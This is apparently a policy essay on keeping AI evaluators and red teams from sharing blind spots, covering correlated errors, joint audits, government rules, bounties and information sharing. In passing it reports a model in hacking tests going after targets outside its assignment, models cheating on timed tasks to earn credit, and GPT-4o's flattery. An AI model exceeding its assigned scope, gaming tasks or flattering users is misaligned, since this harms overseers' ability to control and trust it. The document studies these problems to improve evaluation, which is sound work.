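Separate teams can still miss the same things. CUE-2 couldn't detect this because it counted what its nine teams found and had no way to count what they all missed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) could detect shared misses because they knew the right answers.

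Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each student worked alone from the same written specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if their errors had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared failures involved programs from different universities.

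*Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the causes of the shared failures. Sometimes several students had made the same logical error. In other cases they had made different errors that happened to cause failures on the same difficult inputs. The paper concludes that small changes in working conditions, such as using different programming languages, probably wouldn't have helped much.

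Software theorists have a formula for this. Suppose that each failure mode has some chance of slipping past an evaluator, and that this chance is higher for some failure modes than for others. The chance that two evaluators both miss a randomly chosen failure mode is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *c*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their average miss rates, and *c* is the covariance, which measures how far the failure modes that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the case in which both use the same approach. Then *c* can't be negative, and it is zero only if every failure mode is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the formula to different approaches, for which *c* can be negative.

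Suppose that an evaluator misses 10% of one half of a model's failure modes and 90% of the other half, so that it misses 50% overall. Adding more evaluators gives these results:

| Evaluators | Share of failure modes that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 50% |
| Two with the same strengths | 41% |
| Five with the same strengths | 30% |
| Two with independent errors | 25% |
| Two with opposite strengths | 9% |

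Two evaluators with opposite strengths miss far fewer failure modes than five similar ones. Real evaluators are unlikely to be perfect opposites, so 9% is a best case.

### Which differences help

The formula implies that a difference between evaluators is useful when it changes which failures are hard to find. Testing in a different language clearly does this, and so does worrying about a different threat. An evaluator worried about criminals and one worried about lonely teenagers will write different prompts and count different answers as failures.

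A different method can help for the same reason, as long as it creates situations the other evaluator's method doesn't. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra went after targets outside its assignment, although OpenAI had found no such behaviour in its test with a decoy.

A different funder mostly addresses bias. An independently funded evaluator who runs the usual test suite will still miss whatever that suite misses.

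The easiest difference for a law to require is that evaluators work for separate organisations, but this is also the weakest guarantee that they will find different problems. The nine usability teams found different things when they could choose how to test, but students at two universities who worked from the same specification failed on the same inputs. An AI evaluator who receives a developer's list of dangers, its test suite and three days of access is more like the students than the usability teams.

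Evaluators increasingly use language models to write attacks and to judge whether an answer is harmful, but swapping one model for another may widen the search less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

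Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Both studies used models now well behind the frontier, but both found that errors became more alike as models improved, so there is no obvious reason to expect today's models to be more varied. Suppose that two AI judges each overlook 10% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, both will overlook the same answer only 1% of the time, but if the second overlooks half of what the first does, that rises to 5%. Having people read even a small random sample of the answers might catch more of what both judges miss.

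### How a second auditor can mean less auditing

Adding an evaluator can also change how hard the existing one works. Accountants have argued about this for years, because some countries have required large companies to hire two audit firms to jointly sign one opinion on the accounts.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) model joint audits in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* In their model, pairing a big firm with a small one can produce less precise evidence than hiring the big firm alone, because each firm free-rides on the other. A joint audit can also let a company play its two auditors off against each other to get the opinion it wants, which they call internal opinion shopping. They therefore dispute the usual argument for joint audits, that two firms gather more evidence and are harder to corrupt.

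In a simplified example of free-riding, a day of auditing costs $1,000, and the expected damages for missed errors are $10 million divided by the total number of days worked. A single firm will work 100 days, because after that another day costs more than it saves. If two firms share the audit and split any damages equally, an extra day saves the firm that works it only half as much, so they stop after a combined 71 days.

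Making each firm liable for the full damages brings the total back to 100 days, but the second firm still adds nothing because a day's work by one firm is a perfect substitute for a day's work by the other. If the second firm could find errors that the first could not, the first would have less reason to cut back. Differences between evaluators therefore reduce shared blind spots and make it harder to free-ride.

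The evidence from real joint audits is mixed. France has required them since 1966, while Denmark dropped its requirement in 2005. *Leaving a joint audit system* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) found that Danish companies that switched to one auditor paid lower fees at first, but only if one firm had already dominated the joint audit. A later paper by the same researchers found no clear loss of quality. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye and colleagues, 2016) found that French companies paid more than similar British and Italian ones without getting measurably better audits.

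The result was more favourable in Sweden, where Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012), in *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?*, found that companies that chose joint audits had better-quality accounts. But companies that volunteered for a second auditor may have been more careful to begin with.

These studies mostly measure audit quality by looking for suspicious adjustments to reported profits. That method wouldn't reveal an error that both auditors missed and nobody found later, so the studies can't settle whether joint auditors search more widely. But they don't support the idea that adding a second auditor reliably improves an audit.

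AI evaluators usually publish separate reports, which makes it easier to see what each one did. A rule could preserve this advantage by requiring each evaluator to report separately and list the tests it designed itself.

### What the rules and pledges ask for

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest American pledge. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

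- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
- An outside check by "an independent external auditor or evaluator".
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

Under the accord, an outside evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". One evaluator is enough, and it can do this without looking for dangers the company hasn't thought of, just as someone who checks that every smoke alarm in a building works may not notice a room that has no alarm. As worded, the accord calls only for another sign-off. Duball also notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no way to enforce the accord has been announced.

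Companies can do more than the accord requires, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they took on embedded evaluators in the autumn, but the accord doesn't oblige them to continue. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and best practices. These meetings could spread good tests quickly, or lead all six companies to look for the same dangers.

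The US government has a separate framework for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies will see the details. Nobody outside that group can tell whether the framework requires different searches. Secrecy may stop developers outside the group from training models to pass, but it also keeps other evaluators from knowing which dangers the government already covers.

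The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's new law is the first to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike the accord, the law is binding. But a single audit firm would apparently be enough to meet the requirement, so the law may not lead to several different searches. If auditors mainly check whether developers kept their own safety promises, they will find broken promises more often than unknown failures.

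New York City's 2021 law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their tools, so a missing audit didn't prove that an employer had broken the law.

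### When Europe lets a model skip outside evaluation

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model for each serious risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The outsiders must have expertise in that risk and get adequate access, information and time. The Code also says that testing should include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour.

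This comes closer than the American rules do to requiring a different search. But it has two exceptions, and it doesn't require the outside evaluators to use methods that the developer hasn't used.

If a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, called the safe reference model, that has already been through the full process or was on sale before the Code appeared. Broadly, three things must be true of the new model:

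- It raises no materially different scenarios for how the harm could happen.
- Its scores on lightweight benchmarks for the danger are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences.
- It has no known differences in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

The exception saves scarce evaluators from repeating work on nearly identical models. But it also makes whether anyone searches independently for failures depend partly on a fixed test suite. A new failure mode that the benchmarks don't cover won't affect the scores, and if nobody has discovered it, it won't count as a known difference. The developer could honestly meet all three conditions and skip the outside evaluation that might have found the failure. Limiting how many models in a row could use the exception would reduce this risk with modest extra work.

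### An industry standards body and a letter from evaluators

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

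*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the body's planned duties. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. In September, its planners hadn't agreed whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

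None of these duties requires evaluators to run different searches, and a common standard could make their searches more alike. But the design is unfinished, and a certification scheme could also make searches more varied, for instance by refusing to certify an evaluator that only runs other people's test suites.

The clearest call for variety comes from evaluators themselves, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which over 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed. It asks every frontier company to take on several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let them disagree publicly with one another or with the company's staff. It also asks that evaluators get access like senior employees have and keep their funding when their findings are unwelcome.

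Public disagreement between evaluators shows where more testing is needed. If one calls a model safe and another doesn't, somebody has a reason to find out why, but a joint opinion would hide the disagreement.

But the letter asks for several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas". A company could comply by hiring one organisation for biology, another for cyberattacks and a third for deception. Only one evaluator would then search for each danger, and no other would be in a position to dispute its findings. Having two evaluators work separately on the same danger would better show whether either had missed something.

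Brundage and colleagues more directly address how evaluators search. They propose that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company selected. They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, decision-making and internal use of AI. They define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, though an honest company might still have left a danger untested.

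### Cost and the shortage of evaluators

Each additional evaluator adds to the cost, and one that is similar to the others finds few new failure modes for the money. Suppose a model has 20 failure modes and an evaluation costs $1 million. With the miss rates in the table above, a second evaluator with the same strengths as the first would find about two more failure modes, at around $560,000 per failure mode. One with opposite strengths would find about eight more, at around $120,000 per failure mode. Cost is therefore a strong objection to a rule that only requires two evaluators, but a weaker one if the rule also requires them to have different strengths.

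The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. Suppose each of the six companies in the White House accord needed three evaluators for each of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues list (misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security and wider social harms). That would be 72 assignments a year. If the outside workforce is about 300 people, each assignment would have roughly four, and they would have no time for anything else. A law that came into force too soon could lead evaluators to run the same quick test suite for every client.

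Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates for specialists, and groups of small organisations that pool their expertise. Pooling would let a biology laboratory or a team of Yoruba speakers take part even if it couldn't audit a whole company alone. But if such a group signs a single report, its members will have the same reason to rely on one another as joint auditors do.

Public exercises can quickly add testers for dangers that take local knowledge more than technical training to spot. They are unsuitable for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because both the skills and the answers have to stay within a small group.

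Legal protection might also bring in more evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, rules that shield outside evaluators from legal action over their work. These would help evaluators whom no company has invited, who may be the most likely to look in unexpected places.

### Secrets and lenient evaluators

Every extra evaluator with deep access adds another way a model's weights or a dangerous finding could leak. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers. They propose that a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or that an AI system summarise it for them.

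These measures reduce the risk but may narrow the search. If three evaluators all rely on summaries by the same AI system, they will all miss anything it leaves out. Labs could instead give evaluators different levels of access. Finding a failure in a little-tested language often requires only an ordinary user account, so not every evaluator needs access that would let it steal something valuable.

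Companies may also shop for lenient evaluators, and requiring several evaluators doesn't prevent this. Suppose an evaluator has a 50% chance of missing a certain failure, and evaluators' errors are independent. Two evaluators chosen by someone else would both miss it 25% of the time. But if a company can quietly hire four and publish any two clean reports, it will have at least two to choose from 69% of the time.

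The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to companies choosing their own third-party assessors and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a regulator that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Requiring companies to register every evaluation before it starts would also stop them from dropping bad reports unnoticed.

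In Gujarat, the state assigned auditors to factories at random, which prevented factories from shopping for lenient ones. Random assignment suits a system in which all auditors measure the same pollutants, but in AI it could easily give a company two evaluators who miss the same problems. A clearinghouse could instead group evaluators by method, language and the dangers they study, then draw at random from each group. The company would have no say in who tested its model, and the evaluators would still differ.

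## How can red teams share findings and still search in different places?

Red teams with different methods and funders can still converge on the same few dangers, because they all see the same obvious places to look. How much this overlap wastes depends on how much a second search of the same area adds.

### Three teams and six areas

Suppose a model has six areas of possible danger, with one failure in each. Three red teams have time to search two areas each, and each search has a 60% chance of finding the failure in its area. If all three teams choose the same two areas, they have only a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of all missing a given failure there, but nobody searches the other four.

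| How the teams choose | Areas searched | Failures found on average |
|---|---|---|
| All search the same two areas | 2 | 1.9 |
| All search one area, then take one more each | 4 | 2.7 |
| Each picks two areas at random | 4.2 on average | 2.9 |
| They divide the six areas | 6 | 3.6 |

Teams that choose areas at random, without talking to each other, find one more failure than teams that all search the same two areas. Adding a plan raises the number of failures found by another 0.7. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not clustering, though real teams don't choose at random.

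A second search of an area finds something new only if the first search missed the failure (a 40% chance) and the second finds it (60%), which happens 24% of the time. A first search elsewhere succeeds 60% of the time. If the failure in the area already searched would do harm *A*, and the one in the new area harm *B*, the second search is the better choice only if

0.24*A* > 0.6*B*

or *A* > 2.5*B*. In general, the failure has to matter 1/(1 − *p*) times as much, where *p* is the chance that a search succeeds. If searches succeed 90% of the time, that is ten times as much. If they succeed only 20% of the time, it is 1.25 times, so repeating a search for a well-hidden failure costs little.

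Under the rule, repetition is often the better choice. For example, a model helping someone build a biological weapon matters far more than 2.5 times as much as most other failures. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, which roughly matches the rule.

The threshold changes when the two teams' errors are correlated. If the second team finds only 30% of what the first missed, its search adds 12 percentage points, and a failure has to matter five times as much to justify the search. If the second team runs the same test suite and gets the same answers, it adds nothing, and no failure is serious enough to justify it. If its method catches 90% of what the first missed, the threshold falls to about 1.7. A second team is therefore worth assigning to a serious area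 if it works differently from the first.

Dividing everything has drawbacks too. Each failure gets only one search, which has a 40% chance of missing it, and without overlap the teams can't use capture-recapture to estimate how many they missed. The plan also leaves any area outside the list of six unsearched. A coordinator could leave some time unassigned for searching elsewhere, but each search moved off the list reduces the expected number of failures found there by 0.6.

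### Assigning areas

Governments have tried dividing the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, US, Japanese and Kenyan governments, has run three joint exercises. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, describes the first, a trial on one model led by the US, the UK and Singapore. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

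*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which tested AI agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. Singapore ran the tests, and each institute judged the results in one to three languages. The two models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. English was the safer language for one model but not for the other, so a safe result in English would not have reliably predicted the results in other languages.

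Two other AI models also judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the human judges, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. The second AI judge therefore shared some of the first one's biases.

This division of labour widened the search by language but hardly at all by type of harm. Every language used translations of the same 156 tasks, mostly adapted from public benchmarks, although Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Faults in the shared materials could therefore affect everyone. One simulated tool didn't accept search commands that work on the real website, and agents kept trying them. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that went with it. The institutes chose common tasks because they wanted to study testing methods, and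 the faults were useful discoveries for that purpose.

Red teams could copy the design of the cybersecurity part. The UK, the EU and Australia all ran the same baseline tests on two models, then each varied different settings. They could compare results because they shared a baseline, and varying different settings kept them from simply repeating one another.

Most of the settings made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and ten attempts at a task gave hardly more certainty than five. On the harder benchmark, one model ran out of its text allowance on about 81% of the tasks it failed, yet doubling the allowance barely helped.

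That last finding may not carry over to stronger models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK test in which raising the allowance tenfold improved performance on simulated networks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. If every institute had adopted the smaller allowance as a standard, they would all have underestimated such a model in the same way.

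Assigning each team its own area also leaves gaps where dangers from different areas combine. One team could look only at these combinations, much as one agent in the sepsis study was in charge of the whole program's safety.

### Searching apart before comparing

Teams that work separately and pool their findings later can't copy each other's early ideas. In the third joint exercise, the organisers left the AI judges' verdicts off the sheets that human judges filled in, as participants in the previous round had asked. Red teams could similarly withhold their findings from each other for a fixed period. In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, a week of secrecy preserved almost all the variety in approaches. Nobody knows how long the period should be for AI red teams, but however long it is, they should report a dangerous flaw to the developer at once.

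Evaluators can also keep their tests private, because public tests can end up in a model's training data and other evaluators can reuse them instead of writing their own. OpenAI's guidance recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. But outsiders can't judge how good a private test is or tell what it covers. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing the subject, languages and number of tasks while keeping the tasks secret.

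Under the guidance, a single standard setup suits only comparisons between models, for which evaluators should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup they can build, which will differ from one evaluator to the next. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount.

OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. As a minimum, this resembles the governments' shared baseline. But evaluators with only three days might run nothing else, and then their reports would all describe the model under the same conditions.

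Sharing some methods clearly helps. OpenAI wants evaluators to explain in every report how they checked for problems such as cheating, where a model gets credit without doing the task. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the records and removed successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who copied METR's tasks but not its review could be wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI's guidance leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment (harmful tendencies of the model's own), and new methods may matter most there.

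### Showing where nobody has looked

An evaluator's silence about a danger would be easier to interpret if the evaluator published what it did not test. A useful entry would be specific, such as "We tested fraud in English and French, for two days, without web access. We did not test voice calls or any African language." In the earlier two-party model, knowing whether the other party had checked nearly halved the chance that neither did.

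Such a list would also help attackers choose where to attack, so evaluators might share the sensitive parts only among themselves. And it can include only the gaps its author has noticed.

Filing a search plan in advance would expose gaps while another team still has time to fill them. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they design or run a test, and say so in their reports. This is a weaker requirement, since evaluators wouldn't have to show anyone a plan beforehand. The members also left open what information evaluators should share.

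A rigid plan would suit a red team less well than a test suite, because a red team has to follow up on unexpected results. The team could instead commit to an area and a number of hours, then record any change and the reason for it. It would also need to file the plan with someone other than the developer, who could otherwise prepare the model for the test. Even then, smaller teams that see a respected team's plan might search the same area, causing the clustering that plans are meant to prevent.

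### Paying for new findings

A bounty usually pays only the first person to report each flaw, which gives everyone a reason to look where others haven't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for instance, offered its main prize to the first successful entrant and bound participants to secrecy.

The sponsor of a bounty still decides which findings count. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws, which widened the range of findings it pays for. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bounty excludes content-rule bypasses with no clear safety impact, and that OpenAI also runs private campaigns aimed at particular harms. These limits save staff from reading thousands of trivial reports, but they also draw researchers towards dangers that OpenAI already has in mind.

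Bounties are also a poor way to fund searches that are unlikely to succeed. If a search costs $10,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the prize has to exceed $200,000 for the searcher to profit on average. Someone who searches carefully and finds nothing gets no pay, although the negative result may be useful. Getting people to search neglected areas may therefore require wages as well as prizes.

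In *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, Ivanik and Lukyanov (2026) study a different reward, a premium for unpopular choices. In their model, people answer a yes-or-no question in turn and see all the earlier answers, as Ann, Bob and Carol did, but they must pay for any evidence of their own. Each person earns a reward for being right, minus a penalty that grows with the share of earlier people who gave the same answer.

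Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change your mind, so it is most valuable to someone who is undecided. Without the penalty, a strong consensus leaves everyone confident enough to copy it. The penalty makes the popular answer less attractive as more people choose it, until eventually somebody is torn between the two answers and investigates again.

In one of Ivanik and Lukyanov's examples, a piece of evidence points to the right answer two times in three and costs 5% of the reward for being right. The penalty for giving the same answer as everyone else, *k*, is also measured as a share of that reward.

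| Strength of the penalty (*k*) | Investigations on average | Chance that the group ends up believing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.11 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.11 to 0.46 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 0.46 to 0.74 | 7 | 11% |
| Above 0.74 | 10.6 | 6% |

Raising the penalty further does not lead to more investigation. Once *k* passes about 0.88, some people start giving the unpopular answer even though they believe it is wrong. By the paper's formula, at *k* = 2 the group's beliefs favor the correct answer 94% of the time, but only about 69% of its choices are correct.

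If each investigation has a fixed cost, the search eventually ends whatever the penalty, and some doubt remains unless a single investigation can settle the question. The search can continue until the group learns the truth if people can buy evidence in ever smaller amounts. In one version, evidence of precision *ρ* costs an amount proportional to *ρ*^*β*, while a little evidence is worth an amount proportional to the square root of *ρ* to an undecided person. The cost therefore shrinks faster than the value as *ρ* approaches zero if *β* > ½. Learning is complete exactly when this condition holds and *k* is at least 1.

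The measure of popularity also has to change slowly. In one example where the latest choice counts for 80% of the measure, only the first person investigates. Everyone after that alternates between the two answers and is right half the time.

AI evaluators need a contract, security clearance and time to learn a new model, however small the investigation. Making small investigations easier to start might therefore do more than a larger premium to draw evaluators to neglected subjects. A fund that rewards work on these subjects should probably also judge neglect by years of testing rather than recent headlines.

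Ivanik and Lukyanov's model applies only partly to red teams, because it rewards unpopular answers, while red teams need a reward for searching in neglected areas. Paying evaluators to disagree could lead one to call a safe AI system dangerous. A higher bounty for proven failures in neglected areas would avoid that, since the finder has to produce evidence, but their model doesn't cover this kind of bounty.

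### The case for sharing more

Keeping a flaw secret can be expensive when it affects several companies' models. Suppose a flaw does $1 million of harm a week in each of four models. If its finder tells only one developer and the other three learn of it eight weeks later, the delay causes $24 million in harm. Only a very large gain from independent searching would justify that delay.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participating companies as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes fixing their own systems and designing evaluations.

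The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety procedures. The Forum plans to invite other frontier developers and says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. Private evaluators aren't part of the exchange, so they may spend limited testing time rediscovering flaws that all six member companies know about. The exchange's narrow scope may also exclude problems like GPT-4o's flattery.

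The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, and that sharing shouldn't automatically trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have an obvious interest in that position, but the reasoning is sound for early warning signs, which a company can easily keep to itself. The public has a stronger claim to know about an incident that has already hurt someone.

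Outsiders who find a flaw have to notify each company themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little sign that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Following up work some of them had published in 2025, the researchers built a tool that puts a report into a standard format and sends it to every recipient the reporter chooses.

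OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the flaw-reporting tool, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. They also warn that information about unrepaired flaws could attract attackers, which is one reason the tool doesn't store reports centrally.

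Fear of legal trouble affects where people search. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who worried that a company would suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. Some chose tamer subjects, such as text instead of images. Many waited to see what others could do without being punished, then kept to similar work. Caution thus produces the same clustering as free-riding. The evidence is informal and comes from conversations among the authors and their colleagues.

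*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed both legal and technical safe harbours. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vouch for the researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection, although more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for it.

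In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes, published a standard promise for its clients to adopt. Clients that adopt it agree not to sue over good-faith AI research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work. The announcement named no AI developer that had adopted the promise. OpenAI's new bounty also invites safety research, but eligibility for a reward does not include a promise to keep the researcher's account open.

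Sharing also lowers costs for small institutes. In the third joint exercise, an institute could contribute its knowledge of a language without building any testing software, and the cybersecurity part used code that CAISI had already written. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, argues that countries and companies could share much of their safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Its priorities also include fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release. A shared suite could free some of the money for that screening, though it can't do the screening alone.

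### What to share early and what to hold back

The following order is an inference from the models and experiments, and nobody has tested it on AI evaluators.

| Information | When to share it with other search teams | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Areas searched, hours planned and gaps left | Before testing starts | Lets others fill the gaps |
| Scoring rules, software and known testing faults | Before testing starts | Makes results comparable and saves money |
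| Approaches that have found nothing in a thorough trial | Early, with the method attached | Saves wasted effort |
| Attacks that work fairly well | After a period of separate searching | Others may copy them and stop exploring |
| Overall verdicts that a model seems safe | After the other teams have reported | May persuade others to stop too soon |
| The exact prompts in a private test | Late or never | Reuse makes errors more alike |

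The evidence best supports holding back moderately good attacks. In Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment, the fairly valuable gem stopped people exploring, but the cheap one didn't. It is less clear whether to hold back failed approaches. A note that one method didn't work leaves other methods open, but readers could easily take it to mean that the area is safe.

Serious flaws need a separate rule. Whoever finds such a flaw should immediately tell every developer whose model may have it, and anyone else who can reduce the harm. Those developers could give the details to the staff who repair models and withhold the details from their red teams for a few weeks. The Forum's agreement doesn't require this separation, and a small company where the same three people do both jobs couldn't maintain it.
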